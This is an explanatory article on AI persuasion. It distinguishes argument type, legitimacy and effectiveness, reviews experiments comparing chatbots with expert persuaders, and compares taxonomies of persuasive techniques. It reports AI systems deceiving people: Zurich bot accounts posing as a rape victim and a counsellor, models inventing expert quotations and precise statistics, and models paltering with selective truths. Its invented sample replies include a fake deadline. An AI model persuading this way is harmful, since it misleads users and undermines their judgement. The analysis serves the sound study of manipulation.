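# Kinds of argument in AI persuasion and how to judge whether they are legitimate

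## Three questions about a persuasive message

Persuasion is the use of communication to influence what someone believes, feels or does. Until recently only people did it, but large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it too. Sometimes a campaign or company has instructed them to, and sometimes it happens in passing, when a user asks which candidate or pension to choose and the answer favors one.

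Researchers who study AI persuasion classify persuasive moves by type of argument, such as appeals to evidence, to fear, or to what other people do. Some count how often each type appears in AI-written text. Lawmakers and AI companies address the same messages with rules against manipulation. Both groups hope that the type of argument in a message might show whether anyone should object to it, but the extent to which it can is an open question.

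People often confuse three questions about a persuasive message: what kind of argument it contains, whether using that argument was legitimate (morally acceptable as a way of influencing someone), and whether it worked. Answering one often doesn't answer the others. A doctor who describes lung cancer to a smoker and a swindler who threatens a pensioner with a fake arrest warrant both appeal to fear, but hardly anyone would judge them alike. Whether a message worked also doesn't show whether it was legitimate, since a lie can fail to convince anyone, and so can a careful, well-sourced case for a vaccine.

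The three questions also require different evidence. A reader can usually name the type of an argument from the text, though readers disagree about borderline cases. Measuring efficacy, meaning how much messages change beliefs or behaviour, requires an experiment on people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such experiments, includes only studies that report how human recipients responded, so it excludes studies that merely count argument types. Assessing legitimacy requires a moral judgement, and often a fact that the text does not contain, such as whether a quoted statistic is real.

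### The basic terms

Writers use *persuasion* in a wide and a narrow sense. The wide sense covers both legitimate and manipulative influence. The narrow sense covers only *rational persuasion*, which gives people reasons and evidence they can weigh and reject. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the narrow sense. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses the wide one, partly because a person or an AI system told to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative moves, and researchers need a word for the mixture. The wide sense is safer for discussing AI because it lets us call a message persuasive without implying that it is legitimate.

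Noels and colleagues also require persuasion to be an intentional attempt to change someone in a specified direction. With a chatbot, the intention may belong to whoever wrote its instructions, or there may be none. Defining persuasion in terms of communication and its influence avoids having to decide whether there was an intention and whose it was.

*Manipulation* is influence that works by circumventing, exploiting or impairing a person's judgement, though scholars dispute the exact definition. Simon ties manipulation to deceiving people. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes it from the target's point of view, saying that manipulated people who reflect on their decision feel "played" and cannot understand their own motives. A flatterer who tells only the truth may well fit one description but not the other.

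*Coercion* changes a person's options, by force or by a threat that makes the consequences of refusal too severe. It need not affect anyone's judgement; a victim who hands a wallet to an armed robber has usually judged the situation correctly. *Deception* leads someone to a false belief, normally on purpose, through a statement that is false or one that is true but misleading. *Nudging* means arranging a choice so that people tend towards one option, without making the others much harder or more expensive to choose, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. A nudge may contain no argument. These categories overlap. Deception is a common means of manipulation, and critics of nudging think some nudges are manipulative too.

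### The June 2026 comparison with expert persuaders

Until recently, experiments found language models and people about equally persuasive. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues that pooled seven studies and found no significant difference between the two.

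*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much harder test. The team ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and registered the designs before collecting any data. In the first three, a web application paired each participant at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Each persuasive conversation concerned one of ten UK policy stances, and the median length was 14 minutes. Participants rated their attitude on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the team measured each persuader's effect against the control group.

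The human persuaders were strong. They included winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world-championship-level debaters, and 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The experts could research their issues in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

They were still less persuasive than the AI persuaders, which were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The AI moved attitudes by about 13.9 points in the first two experiments, and the debaters' effect was 6.0 points smaller. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments, but the AI still led by 4.1 points. In the third experiment, the canvassers trailed the AI by 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

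The coached debaters matched the models only when the researchers limited the length and speed of the models' replies. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words a message and replied in under a second. Holding them to roughly the debaters' pace, 55 words a message after a wait of a minute and a half, reduced their effect by 4.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation.

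That finding is already evidence that a message can persuade without being legitimate, because inaccurate claims moved people about as much as accurate ones. It is weaker evidence about types of argument, because all the models in the first three experiments were given the same instruction to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders chose their own methods, and in 71% of their conversations they reported relying more on stories, on their partner's values or on questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, but the methods were not randomly assigned.

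The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, while a control group again had a neutral conversation. All participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out that treatment effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always correspond. Anyone judging whether a message worked therefore has to specify first what it was meant to change.

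The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. In September 2026, the team recontacted its participants, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

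### From the laboratory to the world

Results from elections are consistent with the policy experiments. Some months before the 2024 vote, a team led by David Rand of Cornell University had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Rand said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that a conversation of about six minutes changed some people's choice of candidate, with effects perhaps three to four times those of a standard political ad. If a campaign could buy that at scale, we would expect to see signs of it.

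Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence of AI persuasion after the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and did badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing produced by the ads should have made them underestimate Republicans. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a generated ad is a one-way broadcast, unlike the conversations in the experiments, and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

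Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more relevant. One campaign that canvassed by text message reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed with it for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters targeted. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, in which none of five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. That report dates from 2024, however, so it is weak evidence about current models.

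Linch is more cautious. He thinks current systems are probably somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in the broadest sense. He gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of real-world effects than to the experiments. He also thinks Hackenburg and colleagues oversell the donation result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to ordinary giving. That seems a fair objection to the size of the effect, but a weaker one to the AI's lead over the canvassers, who were asking for the same small sums.

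Linch also reports evidence on the other side. Researchers in Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts appear to have ranked in the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. They did this partly by lying about who was speaking, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch calls the study unethical and, for that reason, more realistic, since people who use AI to persuade illegitimately will not follow a research ethics protocol. Unlike most voters, however, the forum's members had asked for counterarguments.

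Sceptics argue that the difficulty lies in getting people's attention. Participants in an experiment have signed up to read long messages from a stranger, which Tadepalli calls persuasion on "easy mode". Simon also thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The cost may still be competitive, since Simon quotes an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Noels and colleagues, also citing Chen, stress that the expense of getting voters to engage with a chatbot currently limits its use at scale.

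Hackenburg and colleagues concede much of this, writing that sustained text conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey and that their participants were volunteers talking to strangers. The evidence is also narrow. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) observes that earlier work dealt mainly with public policy and drew on samples from the US and the UK. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which funded the June experiments, says the real-world impact of AI persuasion is uncertain.

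So the autumn critics have a good case against the idea of chatbots swinging elections by cold-calling voters, but a weaker one when the person starts the conversation. Someone who asks an assistant for advice is already giving it the attention that campaigns struggle to buy. Marketplace describes candidates who track what chatbots tell voters about them and rework their online profiles to improve the answers. Companies also face growing economic incentives to embed commercial influence in conversations with AI, according to *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The June experiments did not cover this situation, because their participants had not come for advice and could lose at most a pound.

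### Six messages about a retirement fund

Suppose a user asks, "Should I move my retirement savings into this fund?" Each of the six invented replies below might push the user towards yes. Bracketed notes after the second and fifth replies give facts that the user could not learn from the reply itself. The example leaves open whether the claim in the third reply is true and whether the fund would suit this user.

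1. "This fund charges 0.2% a year and your present one charges 0.9%. Both figures come from the funds' own fee documents, which I have linked. On £100,000 that is a difference of about £700 a year."

2. "The fund has gained 31% over the past three years." (The figure is correct. Over ten years the fund did worse than most of its rivals. The assistant had retrieved the ten-year figures as well, and the reply omits them.)

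3. "Most people your age have switched."

4. "Picture yourself at eighty, in one cold room, putting the bread back on the shelf because the heating bill has come."

5. "You need to decide by midnight on Friday. After that the fund closes to new savers." (The fund has no closing date.)

6. "You have always been bad with money, let me decide."

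## The main schemes for sorting persuasive arguments

The six replies about the retirement fund differ in several ways. Two cite figures for the fund, one contains a falsehood, one describes a scene and one insults the user. Which replies belong to the same type of argument depends on which of these differences we sort by. Researchers have sorted by different features, so their schemes, which they usually call taxonomies, often classify the same message differently.

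### Sorting by appeal, by audience and by device

The oldest scheme still in use is Aristotle's, which sorts appeals by what they draw on. *Logos* is an appeal to reason and evidence, *pathos* to the audience's emotions and *ethos* to the speaker's character. A cardiologist urging a patient to take statins could cite a clinical trial (logos), describe a heart attack (pathos) or mention thirty years of practice (ethos). An appeal can fit any of these labels without being true or fair. If the cardiologist had invented the trial, citing it would still be an appeal to logos.

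Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, turned Aristotle's three headings into a scoring system that a computer can apply to English text. It has 15 dimensions:

- Logos: evidence, specificity, logic and cohesion, argumentation, and treatment of the opponent's view.
- Ethos: authority and credibility, politeness, commitment, and style.
- Pathos: sentiment, impact (future gains and losses), engagement, reciprocity, scarcity and urgency, and propaganda.

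Each dimension's score is the average of several of 55 sub-features, which the software detects with word lists and simple rules. Where a sub-feature counts matches, its score is 1 − e^(−0.5r), where r is the number of matches per 100 tokens (roughly, words). Two matches per 100 tokens score 0.63, and eight or more score close to 1. The first retirement reply has four figures in 36 words, and the second has one percentage in ten. If each word is one token, both would score above 0.99 on a sub-feature that counts figures, although the second reply is misleading. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't establish whether a claim is true or an inference valid.

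Some of the dimensions, such as reciprocity and scarcity, fit awkwardly under Aristotle's headings. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence, along with commitment, liking, authority and social proof (the tendency to follow what others do). The principles describe rules of thumb that people live by, such as returning favours. A colleague who says "I covered your shift last month" is relying on reciprocity but needn't stir any emotion, so reciprocity doesn't fit well under pathos.

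The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, sorts persuasion by how the audience processes a message. On the *central* route, people examine the evidence and the quality of the argument. On the *peripheral* route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's credibility or the emotional tone. A text therefore can't be classified without knowing how its reader processes it. One user might open the fee documents linked in the first reply and check the subtraction, while another might see links and pound signs and feel reassured without checking anything. The number of arguments can also work as a cue, since people who care little about an issue may take a long list of reasons as a sign of strength. Gong and colleagues mention this effect but still classify argumentation under logos, which they associate with the central route.

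Propaganda researchers work from lists of recognisable devices. The best-known lists come from SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams build software for the same language task. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, trace how the lists grew from 18 techniques for English news articles to 23 for news in six languages, and then to the 25 that they use themselves. Organisers also extended the list to memes, because, as *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021) illustrates, a picture may appeal to fear while its caption exaggerates. The 25 techniques fall under six headings:

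- Attack on reputation targets a person or group instead of the topic, as in name calling.
- Justification supports a statement with an appeal, for example to authority, popularity, values or fear.
- Simplification leaves out causes, consequences or options, as in a false dilemma.
- Distraction draws attention away from the topic, as in whataboutism.
- Call urges people to act or think in some way without arguing for it, as slogans do.
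- Manipulative wording uses loaded, confusing or exaggerated language to affect the reader emotionally.

Such a list lets annotators point to the words that justify each label, but the devices overlap. *Analyzing Persuasive Strategies in Meme Texts* (2024) cites a meme that reads "Don't expect a broken government to fix itself", which is labelled as loaded language, slogan and name calling. In that training set, 47% of memes had more than one label. The list also has no label for a good argument. It includes appeal to authority but not citing sound evidence, so a careful case for a vaccine could receive no labels, just like text that isn't trying to persuade.

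### Schemes that mix principles

A scheme of 40 techniques in 15 families (13 by Muir and colleagues' count) has become common in studies of AI persuasion. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) used it to audit simulated conversations on everyday topics. The scheme sorts on several principles at once, as the names of its techniques show. *Logical appeal* refers to the content of a message, *non-expert testimonial* to its source, *time pressure* to the circumstances of the decision and *alliance building* to the relationship between the parties. *Confirmation bias* refers to a weakness in the audience's judgement, and *false information* to whether the claims are true.

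This breadth is useful because real replies do all these things, but it makes some labels hard to interpret. For instance, the audit's labelling instructions give "Yes, death due to smoking is tragically common" as an example of confirmation bias because it affirms what the user already thinks, although the sentence is true and a good doctor might say the same.

Poungpeth and colleagues then match their results to the elaboration likelihood model, treating the AI models' heavy use of logic and evidence as persuasion along the central route. But software wrote the users' side of those conversations, so they had no human readers whose thinking they could observe.

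Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, extend the list to 42 techniques by splitting one, *exploiting weakness*, into three. They label 31 of the techniques "aligned" and 11 "misaligned".

Muir's team wanted a scheme for conversation in general, because most earlier ones covered a single setting, such as charity appeals or online grooming. They screened 2,129 records, took techniques from 34 articles and kept those that appeared in several kinds of conversation. Their scheme has 42 techniques grouped under seven strategies: rapport and liking, negotiating, appeals to emotion, appeals to logic, appeals to authority, social proof, and pressure. A strategy is something a speaker tries to do, and the techniques are smaller steps towards it. The techniques under pressure are dissimilar, ranging from threats and intimidation to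 stating contractual terms and seeking sympathy.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by a team based mostly at Google, focuses on the AI system. It identifies six psychological mechanisms and lists the model features that contribute to each. The mechanisms are trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalisation, deception and lack of transparency, manipulative strategies, and alteration of the choice environment. Flattery and politeness, for instance, contribute to trust and rapport.

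El-Sayed and colleagues want to help developers decide which features to fix first, so they rank the mechanisms by risk of *process harm*, the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, whatever the result. They rank deception and manipulative strategies highest and personalisation lowest, but they call the ordering inexact and invite others to contest it.

### The six replies under four schemes

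The table applies four of these schemes to the retirement replies, using both the text and the facts in the bracketed notes. Several placements are debatable. Where no label fits well, the table gives the nearest one or none.

| Reply | Aristotle's headings, 15 dimensions | 25 propaganda techniques | 40 techniques | Six mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sourced fees | Logos: evidence | No label | Evidence-based persuasion | No label |
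| 2. True but selective return | Logos: evidence | No label | Evidence-based persuasion; misrepresentation | Alteration of choice environment: cherry-picking |
| 3. "Most people your age" | Pathos: propaganda | Justification: appeal to popularity | Social proof | Manipulative strategies: social conformity pressure |
| 4. The cold room | Pathos: engagement, impact | Justification: appeal to fear | Negative emotion appeal | Manipulative strategies: stimulation of negative emotions |
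| 5. False deadline | Pathos: scarcity and urgency | Call: appeal to time | Time pressure; false information | Deception and lack of transparency |
| 6. "Bad with money" | No close match | Attack on reputation: questioning the reputation | Exploiting weakness | Manipulative strategies: nearest to gaslighting |

The first reply has no label in the propaganda and mechanism columns because both schemes list things to watch for. El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion but give it no mechanism. A blank is the closest thing to approval in either scheme, but a message with no argument would also be left blank.

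Aristotle's headings group the second reply with the first because both present figures as evidence. The mechanism map separates them because it classifies leaving out relevant information as a way of altering someone's choice. Wei and colleagues use "misrepresentation" to mean distorting information that the speaker has, which arguably covers leaving out the ten-year record. An annotator who had only the text of the reply could not apply either label.

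The schemes disagree most about arguments like "Most people your age have switched," which can be neutrally called social proof. The nearest of the 15 dimensions is propaganda, which Gong and colleagues illustrate with "Everyone who cares about freedom is joining." El-Sayed and colleagues classify statements about what most people do as social conformity pressure, which falls under manipulative strategies, one of their two highest-risk mechanisms. None of these classifications depends on whether the statement is true.

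The cold room is clearly an emotional appeal, but the schemes classify it by different features. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an appeal to fear or prejudice by the reaction it tries to produce, such as anxiety, a sense of threat or hostility. Piskorski and colleagues class it as justification because the fear is used to support a conclusion. A search for loaded language might miss the reply, since "bread", "shelf" and "heating bill" are plain words. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), which maps 23 of the SemEval techniques onto a list of 48 strategies, treats loaded language as only a partial match for emotional appeal, because the emotion can also come from the scenario.

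Three of the schemes would label the false deadline as urgency, and the label would be the same if the fund really did close on Friday. The mechanism map would classify the false deadline as a lie, but it has no entry for urgency, so a true deadline would go unlabelled even if the assistant repeated it in every message to a panicking user.

The last reply doesn't fit Aristotle's headings, because it attacks the listener's character and ethos concerns the speaker's. The propaganda list fits better, since its attacks on reputation can target anyone in the discussion. Gaslighting, which El-Sayed and colleagues describe as an attempt to destabilise someone's sense of reality, is a strong term for a single sentence. The best fit is exploiting weakness, which Wei and colleagues explain as taking advantage of someone's vulnerabilities or insecurities, a description that already contains a moral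 judgement.

### Labels that describe and labels that judge

A label is descriptive, rather than a judgment, if someone could agree that it applies and still think the message was fine. *Time pressure* is descriptive because some deadlines are real, but it would be hard to agree that a message was *exploiting weakness* and still think it was fine. By this test, Aristotle's headings and the two routes of the elaboration likelihood model are purely descriptive, and so are most of the 15 dimensions, with propaganda the obvious exception. The SemEval-style list is largely descriptive, but its "manipulative wording" heading is a judgment. Repetition falls under that heading, so an annotator who marks the refrain of a hand-washing campaign as repetition also formally classifies it as manipulative.

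Wei and colleagues explicitly judge the techniques they list, labelling four of the misaligned ones "distortive" (false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours) and the other seven, which include threats, social punishment and creating dependency, "coercive". They trained models to act as prosecutors and persuade a simulated juror to convict, using trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case comes with a fixed set of evidence, so a second model acting as judge can check the prosecutor's claims against it. This provides a firm basis for labelling a claim false, which most conversations lack because nobody has assembled the relevant facts.

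The coercive labels are less well founded. One of the team's examples of increasingly coercive language is "I urge you to update your belief", but this doesn't change the juror's options, and lawyers routinely say similar things in court.

Schemes that judge the techniques they list also contradict each other. Wei and colleagues count anchoring, the use of an initial figure that people then lean on too heavily, as aligned. El-Sayed and colleagues call it a cognitive bias that models can use to steer people, and place it in their intermediate band of risk. Social proof is missing from Wei's 11 misaligned techniques, while El-Sayed's scheme treats a very similar technique as manipulative. The two teams seem to have different ideas of what makes influence wrong, which a label such as "misaligned" doesn't show. Wei's team looks for distortion and coercion, and El-Sayed's also looks for the exploitation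 of mental shortcuts.

Researchers can also sort techniques by asking people to rate them. Muir and colleagues had 164 UK adults rate 40 of their techniques, after dropping two that people in a pilot study found unclear. Participants imagined that someone wanted them to do something they might be reluctant to do, such as hand over money, work for free or steal from their employer. They rated each technique on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). They also rated how harmful it was, how likely it was to succeed, how much choice it left them and how hidden the speaker's intentions would be.

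Logical reasons had the lowest average rating on the main scale (1.92) and threats had the highest (6.60). The ratings formed two groups instead of the three that theory suggests. Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to a persuasion group and 12 to a group that combined manipulation with coercion, while 10, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, fitted neither clearly. Participants distinguished between referring to a group's opinions (3.44) and applying peer pressure (4.87), a distinction missing from El-Sayed's category of social conformity pressure.

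The ratings of hidden intentions are more surprising. Participants judged the speaker's intentions to be more hidden in the persuasion group (4.12 out of 7) than in the other group (2.53), although many philosophers treat covertness as a mark of manipulation. They rated being friendly and helpful as the most covert technique and threats as the least. This may be partly because the second group included threats and intimidation, which are hard to miss.

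These results indicate how people react to descriptions of techniques, but they are a poor substitute for judging particular messages. Participants rated stating contractual terms (5.04) as more coercive than eliciting guilt (4.49), though telling people what they have signed may simply be honest. They rated "Remind of scarcity" as fairly harmless, but one can only remind people of a shortage that exists, so the rating doesn't apply to a fake deadline.

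Averages on this scale are also hard to interpret. An average near 4, the point marked manipulation, can mean that people agreed a technique was manipulative, or that some thought it harmless and others coercive. Making a request averaged 3.52, but its ratings had the largest spread of any technique. Even for presenting logical reasons, 57 of 159 ratings fell in the manipulative-coercive group, which is understandable because the suggested scenarios included theft from an employer.

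The labels "logical" and "emotional" describe what a message draws on, while "manipulative" means that something is wrong with it, so the three are not alternatives. The second retirement reply is logical in form and, if the omission was meant to steer the user, also manipulative. An annotator who must choose one label will leave out either the type of argument or the fault.

The loss also distorts totals. If a company trained its assistant to replace frightening stories with selective statistics, a chart with these three categories could show emotional appeals falling and logical ones rising, and the company could report an improvement. The chart also couldn't show whether some types of argument are manipulative more often than others, because each message gets only one of the two labels.

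El-Sayed's map has a version of this problem. The paper defines deception as a special case of manipulation, and its definition of manipulation also covers exploiting cognitive biases. Yet it lists manipulative strategies as only one of six mechanisms, alongside deception and a category that includes anchoring. Counting only the entries under manipulative strategies would therefore miss much of what the paper defines as manipulation.

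*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), a study of conversations about giving to charity, shows how the classification of a single technique can affect how much manipulation a study appears to find. It sorts 41 strategies into 11 categories. It describes guilt induction as psychologically manipulative but puts it under norms, morality and values, because guilt works through a sense of obligation. That category is the most common, at 12.6% of the persuaders' turns. The two categories that the study calls overtly coercive, threat or pressure and urgency or scarcity, together make up 0.2%, which doesn't include attempts to make someone feel guilty.

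## Arguments from reasons and evidence

An argument from reasons offers one or more statements, called premises, in support of another, the conclusion. The first retirement reply is an argument of this kind. Its premises are the two funds' fees and the difference between them on £100,000, and its unstated conclusion is that the user should switch. It also depends on an unstated premise, that the funds are otherwise much alike. If the cheaper fund charged £700 a year less but earned £2,000 a year less, switching would leave the user worse off.

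Unlike a mathematical proof, an everyday argument rarely guarantees its conclusion, even when its premises are true. The fee comparison gives the user a reason to switch, but further information could outweigh it. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton sorted such provisional arguments into *argumentation schemes*, templates for common patterns of reasoning such as arguing from analogy or expert opinion. Each scheme comes with *critical questions*. An argument that fits the scheme gives the listener some reason to accept its conclusion, but the listener loses that reason if a critical question turns out to have a bad answer.

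Walton's scheme for argument from expert opinion runs roughly as follows:

- E is an expert in a field that includes claim A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore A is plausibly true.

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, give an example from an AI-written case for AI companions. It claims that the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel called them "an innovative tool for 21st-century mental health", and that the American Psychological Association released a joint statement of support from 500 experts. Walton listed six critical questions for such an argument:

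1. *How credible is E as an expert?* Very. Kandel shared the 2000 Nobel Prize in medicine for research on the nervous system.
2. *Is E an expert in the right field?* Partly. He trained as a psychiatrist, but he made his name with work on memory, not on chatbots.
3. *What did E actually assert?* This is the weak point. Yeo and colleagues use the passage to illustrate the misuse of authority, which includes inventing credentials and quoting experts out of context.
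4. *Is E personally reliable?* A reader would want to know, for instance, whether a company that sells AI companions had paid him.
5. *Do other experts agree?* The 500 experts seem to settle this, but their statement is one more claim to check.
6. *Does E's assertion rest on evidence?* The quotation mentions none, and an innovative tool may not work.

Walton's method separates an argument's type from its quality, while a label like "authority misuse" combines them. The template identifies the type, and the critical questions test the quality. The questions don't assess the conduct of the person making the argument. Someone who repeats a misquotation in good faith makes a bad argument without meaning to deceive anyone.

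### How a misleading argument keeps its form

A false premise doesn't change an argument's form, and an invented source makes the premise harder to doubt because it seems to show how the speaker knows. Another of Yeo and colleagues' examples is an argument against importing medicines, with two figures credited to a World Health Organization report: 15% of imported medicines are counterfeit or substandard, and reports of adverse events are 78% higher for imported drugs than for domestic ones. An exact number like 78% suggests that somebody counted. If the evidence supports only a rough guess, the number is falsely precise, even if it falls in the right range.

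True statements can also mislead, like the selective return figure in the second retirement reply. Yeo and colleagues describe a model that cited a study to claim that cultured meat reduces greenhouse gas emissions by 82% to 87%, but left out that current technology can't achieve this. Psychologists call the use of true statements to create a false impression *paltering*. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, explain paltering by distinguishing the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion. A model can stress suggestive facts, leave out their context, or put two true claims side by side so that together they imply something false. Philosophers disagree about whether selective truth always counts as manipulation, but checking an argument one claim at a time won't catch it.

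An argument can also contain more claims than a reader has time to check. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, the AI made an average of 12.9 specific, checkable claims in conversations with a median length of 5.2 minutes. That is about one claim every 24 seconds, each with its own critical questions.

### What makes conversational AI persuasive

An early study suggested that models persuade best with evidence, real or invented. For *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had its models write arguments of about 250 words under four different instructions. Logical reasoning worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, but the most persuasive instruction let the model make up facts and sources. The study tested single messages instead of conversations, and Anthropic has since replaced those models several times,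 so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test, run a year before Hackenburg's comparison with expert persuaders. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Most participants chatted with a model instructed to argue for a position, and the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. These participants rated their agreement with the position before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

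For each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. One was to use plenty of facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, appeal to what similar people think, frame arguments in terms of the participant's own moral values, or use *deep canvassing*, which means drawing out someone's views at length before arguing. The simplest instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible.

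Asking the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving attitudes by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, against 8.3 for the plain instruction, which named no strategy. Moral framing and deep canvassing did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found the same for interactive messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message.

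The team also counted the models' checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the experimental conditions. This is weaker evidence than the effect of the instructions, because the researchers randomised the instructions but not the number of claims. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. A model that makes more claims may also sound more expert or thorough, which could explain some of the persuasion. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that shorter, slower replies persuaded less, which fits the idea that quantity matters.

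These models had orders to persuade, so the results concern which methods work, and not how often models choose those methods unprompted.

### Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose

A model with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 data on a scale from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the team's threshold for accuracy, but the share was lower in several of the most persuasive conditions.

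When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The team also trained a second model to pick whichever of at least twelve candidate replies was most likely to persuade. With open-source Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

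In the conversations that the team expected to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, it averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Multiplying these figures gives six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the first group and about one per conversation overall.

The inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people. Once Hackenburg and colleagues took the total number of claims into account, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling a Llama model to use fabricated information didn't significantly change its persuasiveness either, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. That test is therefore too weak to support a heading in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, which describes AIs as equally persuasive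 "when they're telling the truth or lying". Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of persuasion than its cause. A model pushed to supply more facts may run out of good ones, though the experiments didn't test this explanation.

### Three elections

The six-minute conversations that David Rand described to Marketplace come from a series of election experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the top two candidates. The experiments took place before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections.

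More than 2,000 people took part in the US experiment. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the AI that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The health-news site The Doctor Will See You Now reports much larger shifts, of about ten points, outside the US. Vargiu and Nai (2025) add in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary for *Nature*, that conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about a candidate's personality, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

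Lin and colleagues also found that politeness, fact-based arguments and responses tailored to the person were associated with more persuasion, while attempts to provoke anger were not. A referee of the draft, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, which covered only the US experiments, objected that this evidence was only correlational, since a strategy that appears in successful conversations need not have caused their success. In the published research, the researchers tested the role of facts more directly by limiting the chatbots' ability to offer them. *The Doctor Will See You Now* reports that persuasion then fell sharply, which agrees with Hackenburg's result.

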